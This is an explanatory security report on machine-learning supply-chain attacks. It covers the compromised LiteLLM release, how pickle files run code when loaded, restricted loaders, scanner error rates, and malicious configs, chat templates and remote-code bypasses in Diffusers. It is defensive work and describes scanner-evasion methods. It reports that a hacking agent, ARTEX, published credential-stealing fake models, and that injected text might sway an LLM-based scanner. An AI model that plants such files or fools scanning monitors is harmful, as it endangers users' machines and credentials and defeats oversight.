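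A fuller build record might also have helped. Build provenance, a format defined by the supply-chain framework SLSA, can list the materials that went into a build. LiteLLM planned to add it after the March attack. But a record that GitHub generates automatically will reliably include the workflow's own repository and may omit a second repository that the workflow fetches. Even with a complete list, somebody would have had to notice the hyphen or have configured a program in advance with the expected source.

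Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the compromise. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, reports that the security company SafeDep made this comparison and found three files in the installable packages that appear nowhere in LiteLLM's public code. The accompanying source archive did not include those files, but its build settings had an added line to include the folder that held them.

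The comparison took some skill because honest releases also differ from their source. SafeDep found that the archive matched a commit from about two hours after the one officially labelled v1.107.0, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless additions that also appear in LiteLLM's genuine releases, and the fifth was the attacker's line. A check that flagged every difference would also have flagged the clean version 1.106.2. Flagging only new files that run code would produce far fewer false alerts, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

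| Check | Malicious 1.107.0 | Honest LiteLLM releases |
|---|---|---|
| File matches the hash on PyPI | Passes | Pass |
| Attestation names `BerriAI/project-releaser` | Almost certainly passes | Pass |
| Attestation names `BerriAI/litellm` | Fails | Fail |
| Release repository is at a known commit | Fails | Pass until the instructions change |
| Package is identical to the public source | Fails | Often fail |
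| Package has no unexplained new code files | Fails | Should pass |

The public log may still have been useful after the event. The attacker deleted the records of the pipeline runs from GitHub within 15 minutes of publication, but could not have deleted an entry from Sigstore's log. If LiteLLM's staff had set up alerts for new log entries in the project's name, one would have gone out at about 11:40, nearly half an hour before Upwind's report, but it would have helped only if someone was awake at that hour to read it.

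The clean-up shows how signature checks produce false alarms. LiteLLM had told users to verify its Docker images against a signing key fixed at one commit, which it called the strongest method. The official pipeline signed the October release, so the malicious images presumably passed this check. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October, after which clean images failed the check for anyone who still had the old key. GitHub did not at first show the commit that introduced the new key as verified, which would also have looked suspicious to a careful user. LiteLLM resolved that by 30 October and published the new key's fingerprint. In November it switched to signing without a stored key.

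A team should therefore treat a changed key or identity like a missing attestation, by waiting and confirming the change through a channel that doesn't depend on the account or repository in question. Confirmation can be difficult after a break-in, because the same few compromised accounts may control the project's website, code and announcements. Waiting is easier, and as in March, a team that held every new version for a day would have avoided the October release whether or not it checked signatures.

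## How loading a pickle file can run code, and what the format alone tells you

A model's file format is one of the easiest warning signs to check because a team can see it before downloading anything. Defenders worry most about pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and some of those instructions call functions. Python's *pickle* documentation warns, "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

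### A small program for a stack machine

When a program loads a pickle file, Python runs a simple interpreter that carries out the file's instructions once each, in order, until it reaches a stop instruction. The interpreter keeps unfinished objects on a stack. New objects go on top, and most instructions work on whatever is there. Comments in Python's source code describe the interpreter as limited, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

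Loading a pickle file can run code because one of the instructions in the format can call any function installed on the computer. The file stores functions and classes only by name, and Python fetches their code from the libraries on the machine that loads the file. A function or class named this way is called a global. Python's standard library includes functions that run system commands, so an attacker can call one of those without hiding a program in the file.

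Qin and colleagues sort the security-sensitive instructions into import, call and alter. An import fetches a global, a call runs it, and an alteration changes an existing object. The harmless example below does all three. It prints "hello" and builds a small dictionary, Python's structure for labelled values.

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Create an empty dictionary | `{}` |
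| 2 | Add the text "greeting" | `{}`, `'greeting'` |
| 3 | **Import** the function `print` | `{}`, `'greeting'`, `print` |
| 4 | Add the text "hello" | `{}`, `'greeting'`, `print`, `'hello'` |
| 5 | Wrap the top item as a list of arguments | `{}`, `'greeting'`, `print`, `('hello',)` |
| 6 | **Call** the function with those arguments | `{}`, `'greeting'`, `None` |
| 7 | **Alter** the dictionary by storing the result under "greeting" | `{'greeting': None}` |
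| 8 | Stop and hand over the top item | (empty) |

The word appears on the screen at step 6. The function `print` returns `None`, Python's empty value, which replaces the function and its argument on the stack. The program that loaded the file receives the dictionary only at step 8, after the call has happened, so inspecting the loaded object for signs of trouble would be too late to prevent the call.

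Step 7 changes a dictionary that the file created. The same kind of instruction can also change an imported object that belongs to the running program, and so affect code unrelated to the model.

A user can safely inspect a pickle file with Python's *pickletools*, which lists the file's instructions without running them. The similar command `python -m pickle` loads the file to display the finished object, so it runs any code the file contains. A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive with the pickle inside, so the user has to unpack it before inspecting the pickle.

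Few people will want to read the whole listing, which averaged about 3,000 steps per model in tests by Qin and colleagues. The list of imports is much shorter. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined models from 16 machine-learning libraries and found between 3 and 63 different imports per library.

### Why model formats adopted pickle

PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, uses pickle by default to save and load files. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this lets users save arrays of numbers as part of ordinary Python objects. A researcher can put the weights, the training settings and a record of progress in one file without designing a format. Pickle handles most Python classes with no extra code. It also leaves the code of those classes out of the file, so people can still load older models after a library's developers fix a bug.

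With version 2.3, released in 2003, Python's developers abandoned "any pretense" that loading an untrusted pickle file might be safe. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk as acceptable while machine learning was young. It became much harder to accept once people routinely downloaded models from strangers.

Ordinary models need the import and call instructions, so finding them in a file is not a sign of an attack. To restore an array of weights, a PyTorch pickle imports one of PyTorch's own rebuilding functions and calls it, just as the example imports and calls `print`.

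Some harmless models import functions that attackers favour. One is `getattr`, which retrieves part of an object by name and could help an attacker reach a dangerous function indirectly. Models from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition systems, use it to find the method that runs their object detector. Qin and colleagues found another harmless model that uses it to look up training options.

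### Formats that hold only data

One remedy is a format with no instructions to run, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name or call a function, so nobody could write the `print` example in it.

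GGUF, which appeared in August 2023 and is popular for running language models on personal computers, also stores data rather than Python instructions. Neither format rules out a harmful chat template or a flaw in the loading program.

Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file can't store arbitrary Python objects, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. For common designs, it comes from a library such as Transformers. For unusual ones, it may come from Python files in the model's own repository, through `trust_remote_code`. In that case, loading the model can still run malicious code, from those Python files rather than the weights file.

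Teams can convert a pickle model to safetensors themselves, but the usual method loads the pickle once. That load should happen on an isolated machine with no credentials. The converted file has a new hash, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover it, so the team needs to record the new hash itself.

Converting a model to safetensors often leaves the old pickle file in place. Kellas and colleagues found that popular repositories with both kinds of file had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. People also add pickle files when they adapt a model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors, but the researchers found adapted versions of all three with an added pickle file of training settings. The model doesn't normally need this file to run, so a team can leave it out of the download.

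### Loaders that permit only listed globals

The other remedy keeps the format and restricts the program that reads it. Python lets developers replace the function that looks up globals, so they can check every name against a list before importing it. PyTorch applies the same idea in its weights-only mode, which has been the default since version 2.6. Comments in PyTorch's source code describe a short list of its own array types, the functions that rebuild them, and a few standard containers. The mode also limits which objects a file may alter. It would stop the example at step 3, because `print` isn't on the list.

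A short list of allowed imports blocks many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that weights-only mode would not load. Many of the blocked imports came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these refusals. It reads the source code of a model's library, works out which globals a genuine model of that type should need, and permits only those. It keeps a separate, shorter list of the functions a file may call. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall puts a dummy object in its place and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many harmless models import things they never use, such as classes left over from training, and this approach lets those models load.

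The researchers tested both loaders on 252 harmless models. PickleBall refused 51 (20.2 per cent) and weights-only mode refused 95 (37.7 per cent).

| Library | Harmless models | Refused by weights-only mode | Refused by PickleBall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| flair | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 51 | 36 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 0 | 0 |
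| Total | 252 | 95 | 51 |

Weights-only mode either accepted all of a library's models or refused them all, so the overall rate depends heavily on which libraries the researchers included. A team that uses only the eleven libraries in the second-to-last row would have no refusals, but one that works with YOLO would find weights-only mode useless without changes, and PickleBall would still refuse 44 of the 63 YOLO models. The YOLO failures occurred because the models used inconsistent names for the same parts of the library.

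PickleBall is a research prototype, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before it could analyse them. Preparing a list took a median of only 14 seconds per library, and the checks added an average of 2.6 per cent to loading time.

Both loaders blocked all 84 files in the malicious collection, though Qin and colleagues later found that one of the files was harmless. This is a good result, but the attackers behind those files were probably not trying to get past either loader. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack.

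The security company Trail of Bits takes a similar approach with its tool Fickling. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a list of allowed imports drawn from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories. An allowed import must not be able to run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch other globals, or load another pickle. In the company's own test, the tool blocked every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of clean ones. The clean files came from the same hub as those used to build the list, which probably improved the result. Qin and colleagues got far worse results when they ran Fickling as a scanner with its much shorter default list. Refusals are also hard to eliminate under these rules. They exclude `getattr` because it reads parts of objects, so a loader that follows them strictly has to refuse the YOLO models that need it.

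When a loader refuses a model that people want, someone tends to switch the protection off. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, did this for all their users. One flair model with more than a million downloads loads through a function that explicitly disables weights-only mode, so its users may wrongly believe they have PyTorch's default protection. A safer response is to find out what the refused global does and, if the user judges it safe, add only that global to PyTorch's allowlist.

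A refusal alone is modest evidence that a file is malicious. In the PickleBall test, the loader refused every malicious file and about a fifth of the harmless ones, so a refusal was about five times as common among malicious files. If 1 in 10,000 files were malicious (an invented figure), a refusal would raise the chance that a file is malicious to about 1 in 2,000. The name of the refused global is usually much more informative. A NumPy class is almost certainly harmless, but there is no obvious reason for a model to include a function that runs system commands.

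### Flaws in weights-only mode

A restricted loader can also have bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let a crafted model run commands even when the user had turned on weights-only mode. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6.0.

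A second flaw became public in January 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory during a weights-only load and might then run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation at the end of that month.

A team that updated to 2.6.0 because of the first flaw would still have the second. The security tracker for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, listed the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable (*CVE-2026-24747*). A team should therefore check which version of PyTorch it runs before relying on weights-only mode.

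### How common pickle is and how much weight it deserves

Qin and colleagues' survey gives the best recent count of pickle files. It covered only Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 per cent) contained pickle files, with 9,544 files in all. The most popular of these 929 repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

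File names are an unreliable guide to the format. The researchers first searched for 13 file extensions that often indicate pickle. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 1,266 of the files they found, so they checked those themselves and found that 580 did not need pickle.

Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher share, 44.9 per cent, in March 2025. Their survey included popular repositories of every age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones, so the difference doesn't mean that pickle use fell by four-fifths in little more than a year. Together, the figures suggest that pickle is now uncommon in new models but that many older pickle models are still heavily used. In the March 2025 data, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

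These shares let us estimate how much the format alone reveals. If every malicious model were a pickle and 1 in 10,000 models were malicious (again an invented figure), a pickle model would have about a 1 in 930 chance of being malicious among new models, where 9.3 per cent use pickle. In a collection where 44.9 per cent use it, the chance would be about 1 in 4,500. These figures are too high because not every attack uses pickle. The fake Privacy Filter and the fake Qwen2 models relied on ordinary scripts.

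Qin and colleagues inspected 706 files by hand, including 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious in any of them. The files came from popular repositories and weren't a random sample, so an obscure upload may well be riskier.

The pickle format is therefore almost no evidence of malice, but it is a good reason to take easy precautions. If the repository also offers safetensors, the team can download only that version. If it doesn't, the team can list the imports with `pickletools`, try weights-only mode in an up-to-date version of PyTorch, and convert the model on an isolated machine. Blocking pickle altogether would be reasonable for a team that uses only recent language models, but a team that depends on YOLO or flair would lose models it needs.

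## How well scanners tell malicious pickle files from harmless ones

A scanner inspects a pickle file before anyone uses it and reports whether the file looks malicious. Unlike a restricted loader, it doesn't stop the file from loading. The team decides whether to use the file, so the report is only useful if it is usually right. In published tests, scanners flagged anywhere from under 1 per cent to all of the harmless files, and results for the same scanner can differ nearly as much between tests.

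### How each type of scanner decides

Most scanners extract the names of the globals that a file imports, without loading it, and compare them with a fixed list. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, flags any file that imports a forbidden global, such as a function that runs system commands. It passes all other files, including any that import dangerous globals its developers didn't think to list. Fickling instead has a list of permitted globals and flags any file that imports something else. Its default list contains only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so it flags almost any file that uses a machine-learning library. PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses, combines the two kinds of list and treats a global that is on neither as suspicious.

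*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) classifies files by their mix of instructions instead of using lists. It counts how often each type of instruction appears in a file and divides by the total number of instructions. In the eight-step example in the previous section, two steps add text, so that instruction's share is 25 per cent. A classifier learns from labelled files which mixtures are typical of malicious ones. It receives only these shares, not the functions' names, so it can't distinguish a call to a harmless function from a call to a dangerous one if the instructions are otherwise the same.

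ModelTracer loads a pickle file and records the Python functions that run and the requests that the program makes to the operating system. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) used it on 12,973 models in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They searched the logs for a fixed set of suspicious actions, such as starting another program or opening a network connection, and checked the results by hand. ModelTracer has to run on an isolated machine because loading a malicious file runs its code.

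DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works out what a file would do without letting it do anything dangerous:

1. It starts the normal loading function for that type of model, such as PyTorch's, which unpacks the file and finds the pickle inside.
2. It intercepts the pickle before Python runs it and goes through the instructions itself. It carries out the routine ones. If an instruction would import, call or alter something that isn't on PyTorch's list of safe globals, DITTO only makes a note of the operation and its arguments.
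3. It keeps the steps that could matter for security, together with the earlier steps they depend on, and discards the rest.
4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether these steps rebuild a model or do something else.

One malicious file in the study had 258 steps. DITTO kept only the two that imported `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and called it on text the attacker had written. Discarding routine steps also makes the verdicts more accurate. When the researchers gave the language model the full record of every file, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

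### What Hugging Face runs and what its labels mean

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to its *Malware Scanning*. If any file is unsafe, visitors see a warning for the whole repository. A file with no badge hasn't passed; its scan may still be waiting to run or may have failed.

The hub shows the results of several scanners. PickleScan lists the imports next to each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. Two commercial scanners, Protect AI's Guardian and one from the security company JFrog, also check model files. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's tool analyses any code it finds inside a model to reduce false alarms. VirusTotal (2025), which collects verdicts from many antivirus programs,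 announced in October that its results would also appear on the hub.

The hub also runs ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program that for years did not detect pickle attacks. In August 2025, Cisco, which develops ClamAV, announced that the program could now detect risks from loading common model files. The improvement seems small. When Ohayon and colleagues tested version 1.5.1, it caught 4 per cent of the malicious pickle files in one collection and 27 per cent in another, so a clean result is very weak evidence that a pickle file is harmless.

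With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own test files to work out how the hub combines these results. The final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives. This reduces missed attacks, but a single scanner's mistake is enough to get a harmless model labeled "unsafe".

The label "safe" means only that no scanner reported a problem. Two of the uploaded files exploited flaws in Skops, a format for small statistical models. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops at the time. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for both files, JFrog's reported "not a model", and the final label was "safe". This matters because people take scanning into account. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with built-in scanners.

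Alerts are common. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, so roughly 4 per cent of the repositories had at least one alert. In Qin and colleagues' survey of popular new repositories, 34 per cent of the pickle files with a valid scan result had the label "caution", which is so many that the label gives little information beyond the fact that the file is a pickle.

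All 21 "unsafe" files in that survey were harmless, and most were adapted YOLO models. The sample is too small to prove that the label is always wrong. If 13 per cent of such files were malicious, a sample of 21 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The label therefore still deserves attention, especially on an obscure upload.

### The DITTO tests

Qin and colleagues ran two tests. The first used 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, the 21 "unsafe" ones, and nine malicious files they built themselves. The second used all of these plus 336 files from the PickleBall collection. The rates in the table leave out any file that the scanner failed to process.

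| Test and sample | Scanner | Scans completed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First: 706 harmless, 9 malicious | ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | 2 of 2 |
| | PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | 0 of 2 |
| | Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | None scanned |
| Second: 959 harmless, 92 malicious | ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| | PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| | Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
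| | DITTO (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling flags nearly every file in this configuration, so its alerts don't help tell malicious files from harmless ones. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. ModelScan looks like a reasonable compromise only if you ignore the incomplete scans.

Judging from the published rates, ModelScan finished scanning 83 of the 92 malicious files and missed seven of those. It therefore flagged 76, and the other 16 (17 per cent) either passed or produced no result. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven malicious files that it couldn't process.

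A team has to decide what to do with files that a scanner fails to scan. Letting them through will admit some of the malicious files that are hardest to read. Holding them back is safer, but it also blocks many harmless files. ModelScan failed on about 209 of the 959 harmless files and flagged about 37 more, so a team with this rule would hold back roughly a quarter of its harmless models. With PickleScan, it would hold back about 29 per cent. This inconvenience is a good reason to choose a scanner that can read the formats the team uses.

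The choice of samples also affects these figures. Hugging Face's own scan had failed to cover most of the harmless files in the first test, so they may be harder to scan than average. The same researchers designed DITTO and the test, and they built some of the malicious files to demonstrate weaknesses they had found in the other scanners, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### What no misses in 92 files can support

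DITTO detected all 92 malicious files, but by the usual 5 per cent statistical standard, this result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. A scanner that misses a share *p* of malicious files has a (1 − *p*)^92 chance of catching all 92. That chance is about 40 per cent if the miss rate is 1 per cent, and 5 per cent if it is 3.2 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the 92 files are a random sample of the malicious files a team will meet. But most of the 92 came from collections of known attacks, and new attacks may be harder to detect. Some attackers also design files to get past scanners. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report that the strongest variant of their technique had a 63 per cent evasion rate across the scanners they tested.

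DITTO's verdicts also depend on which language model it uses. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model. Replacing it with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, cut false alarms from 7 to 3, but DITTO then missed 24 of the 92 malicious files (26 per cent). With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

The 24 missed files were harmless demonstrations that, for example, used a system command to print a message. A useful scanner should still flag them, even though GPT-4.1-nano was arguably right to call them benign, because a similar command could delete files and a model has no need to run either. Gemini's perfect result has the same statistical limit as the default's, and the case for choosing Gemini is a little weaker than it looks because the researchers compared all three models on the same files.

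DITTO raised 20 false alarms across three runs. In 13, the extracted steps didn't contain enough information to establish that the file was harmless, so the language model flagged the file as a precaution. In the other seven, the language model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. For one NVIDIA model, it described the steps as ordinary reconstruction, found nothing malicious, and then answered "likely malicious". A person can catch errors like these quickly by reading the explanation, which a scanner that only names the offending global doesn't provide.

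An attacker could also put text in the file to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still identified the attack, but one test is very weak evidence of how it would do against someone who keeps trying. DITTO takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about a fifth of a second for the other scanners, although few teams download enough models for this to matter.

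### SafePickle and the disagreements between tests

Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested SafePickle on separate parts of their own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious pickle files. In testing, the best version missed 12.5 per cent of malicious files and flagged 3.1 per cent of harmless ones. These percentages suggest that the test set contained only 16 malicious files and that SafePickle missed two, so the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

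SafePickle did much worse on files from outside the collection it was trained on. On the PickleBall collection, it still caught 93 per cent of malicious files, but it also flagged 39.2 per cent of harmless ones. A version trained on part of that collection flagged only 3.9 per cent of harmless files. SafePickle therefore seems to learn what harmless files look like in a particular collection, so a team would probably need to retrain it on the kinds of models the team uses.

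PickleScan did better than SafePickle on the PickleBall collection in both respects. It caught 97.2 per cent of malicious files and flagged 7.5 per cent of harmless ones. The researchers summarise each scanner with an F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error in a single number:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The published scores are 86.79 per cent for PickleScan and 81.22 per cent for SafePickle. SafePickle's score is hard to reconcile with the other published results. With 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, its rates correspond to about 76 malicious files caught, 6 missed and 100 false alarms, which gives a score of only 59 per cent. The gap between the two scanners is therefore probably much larger than the published one.

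SafePickle caught all nine malicious files in a set whose unusual packaging defeats other scanners. It also caught all five files in a set of real malware, while PickleScan and ModelScan each caught four. It takes less than a thousandth of a second per file. Its code is proprietary, so other researchers can't check the original classifier, but they can use the published dataset and rebuild the classifier from the description.

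The same study's error rates for the established scanners are very different from those other researchers found. The table shows the share of harmless files each scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Kellas and colleagues: 252 files (PickleBall) | Ohayon and colleagues: 255 files (PickleBall) | Ohayon and colleagues: 648 files (own collection) | Qin and colleagues: 959 files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | At most 6% | 100% | 100% | 4.9% |
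| PickleScan | – | 7.5% | 100% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | – | 42.9% | 14.3% | 99.5% |

(The first figure is a maximum because Kellas and colleagues mention 16 false alarms by scanners in one place and none in another.)

The first two columns describe almost the same harmless files, yet ModelScan flagged few or none in one test and all of them in the other, so the two groups must have set up the tool or interpreted its output differently. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious if ModelScan reported any issue, which may have included minor ones. VirusTotal caught only about 8 per cent of malicious files in their test, but they looked up each file's hash instead of submitting the file, so VirusTotal could recognise only files that someone had already sent to it.

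Fickling's results also depend on its settings. Trail of Bits reported a low false-positive rate using a much longer list of permitted imports than the default list that Qin and colleagues tested. An error rate therefore describes a scanner together with its version, its settings and the rule for turning its output into a verdict. A team can get a good estimate of the false-positive rate for its own situation by running the scanner on the models it already uses and calculating the share flagged, since almost all of those models will be harmless.

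### When the same function has honest and hostile uses

Many of these errors occur because attackers and honest developers use the same functions. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged a YOLO model for importing `getattr`, which YOLO models need. They also flagged a weather model from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, for importing `functools.partial`. The weather model uses this function, which fills in some of another function's settings in advance, to build its layers.

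No list of forbidden functions can reliably separate malicious pickle files from harmless ones. A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag thousands of harmless models, but one that allows it will miss attacks that depend on it. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files, five of which used functions that weren't on its forbidden list. Adding those functions would help only until attackers found others that weren't listed.

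DITTO passed both the YOLO model and the weather model because it checks what a file does with `getattr`. In the YOLO model, `getattr` retrieves a method from a known part of the library, and nothing afterwards accesses the network, the file system or another program. A person can make the same check by hand on a single flagged file, using the `pickletools` listing.

Scanners also make mistakes on Keras models, which can contain a Lambda layer that holds the developer's own Python code. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a Keras model with a Lambda layer that did nothing. JFrog's scanner labelled it "unsafe" in a report that mentioned malicious code, and Protect AI's labelled it "suspicious". When the researchers uploaded a malicious Lambda layer in the newer Keras format, Protect AI's scanner found no issue. Its rule seems to have checked only for the presence of a Lambda layer, and to have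 done so unreliably.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

A scanner can also fail because it reads a model file differently from the program that loads it. The file may contain a pickle inside an archive, and each library has its own way of finding and unpacking it. If its method differs from the loader's, the scanner may overlook the pickle, stop too early or exit with an error, while the loader runs the pickle's instructions.

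In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. When loaded, each opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the machine. The pickle files were damaged shortly after the malicious instructions. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so the attack ran before Python reached the damage and stopped with an error. The scanner PickleScan checked that the file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error and never warned about the one in the file.

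ReversingLabs confirmed this with two test files that differed by a single byte. Both wrote a short text to disk when loaded, but PickleScan warned only about the intact file, not the damaged one. The company thought an unusual compression format had probably also helped the two models escape detection. That format prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs judged that they looked more like a trial of the method than a finished attack. It reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files.

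That change fixed one difference between PickleScan and Python's loader, but others remain. In Qin and colleagues' tests, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not process seven of the malicious files because of how they were packaged, though the usual loading functions can open them. DITTO avoids this problem by letting the library's own loading function find the pickle, provided the user chooses the right function. By default, DITTO chooses the function based on the file's extension, which can be wrong.

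For a team using one of the older scanners, an error message is worth investigating. Harmless files cause scan errors too, and ModelScan's figures show how often. But if a file also fails to load properly, it may have run code before failing, so the team should check the machine before trying again.

### Watching what a model does to the computer

Running a model on an isolated machine avoids both of these problems in principle, because the real loader reads the file and the scanner observes the result. Detection still depends on what the scanner looks for. ModelTracer, which looks for a fixed set of suspicious actions, missed 40 of the 84 malicious files (47.6 per cent) in Kellas and colleagues' test, a far worse result than ModelScan's.

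A newer system called MOAT, described in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), instead uses lists of expected actions and flags anything else. The approach is based on the researchers' observation that models behave much more predictably than ordinary programs. Loading a model from a local disk involves reading certain files and reserving memory, and there is no obvious reason for it to contact a remote server. To build the lists, the researchers ran about 1,600 models that they took to be harmless, recorded what each did to the computer, and checked by hand that an attacker couldn't abuse the actions they planned to allow. Each combination of library and stage of use has its own list of between 4 and 21 entries.

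The researchers tested MOAT on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstrations of known flaws or attacks, and 334 models from the PickleBall collection, and observed no false alarms or misses. If essentially all the Hugging Face models were harmless, the true false-positive rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 26,000. The evidence on misses is much weaker because it comes from roughly a hundred malicious files, about as many as in the DITTO test.

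MOAT can also monitor a model while it answers requests, which matters because some attacks begin only after loading. But it monitors only the test run, so an attack that triggers only on a certain date or kind of computer could still get through. Digregorio and colleagues suggest combining a quick scan of the file to reject known attacks with a monitored run to catch new ones.

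## Malicious content outside pickle files: templates, configuration and hidden bytes

A model can be harmful even if it has no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine. In November 2026, researchers found attacks on Hugging Face that used Python files named in a model's configuration, altered chat templates, and a program hidden at the end of a GGUF file. A defender can check for all of these without running the model.

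### Configuration that points to Python files

A Transformers model comes with a `config.json` file that describes the model's structure. If the model includes its own Python code, the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which code files to use. With `trust_remote_code` on, the library runs those files before it reads any weights.

Users, hub operators and contributors each tend to assume that one of the others has checked the code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes users who trust the hub's defaults, operators who trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors who depend on the hub for isolation and verification.

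On 24 November, the AI agent that had returned to Hugging Face under a new name that month published a fake Llama model whose `config.json` pointed to Python files that stole credentials. The agent had put the same code in two pickle files and written a chat template that tried to run commands on the machine. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attack came from ARTEX, an agent built for hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

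PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks those pickle files, and Transformers blocks the template's commands by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Some other servers run templates without one. Neither protection helps a user who has turned on `trust_remote_code`, because the Python files run anyway.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted its OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loads. Under its new name, it published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

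The most downloaded fake Qwen2 model also had no weights. A model can't run without weights, so their absence is a strong reason to stop, although some legitimate repositories contain only a tokenizer or an unfinished upload. The agent's first fake would have passed a quick look at the file list because its malicious pickle files had the extension `.bin`, which PyTorch weights often have.

### Flaws in the remote-code safeguard

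Leaving `trust_remote_code` off protects a team only if the library enforces the setting. Besides the Transformers flaws described earlier, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports several in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. These flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, even with the setting off.

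*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the flaws had a common cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point in the program and loaded it at another, so an attacker only had to give the two steps different inputs.

- **A file that the check overlooked.** If the user hadn't named a custom pipeline, the loader turned the empty setting into the file name `None.py` and looked for that file in the repository. The check didn't flag it.
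- **A change between two requests.** The library checked the configuration in one request to the hub and fetched the files in a second, about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the repository in between could get unchecked code onto the machine. The publisher of a popular model could make such a change briefly and expect to catch a few of the many people downloading it.
- **A check of the wrong repository.** A user can load a model from one repository and its pipeline code from another. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that the library checked the first repository's file list and then ran code from the second, even with remote code explicitly turned off. A related variant skipped the check when the model was already on the user's disk.

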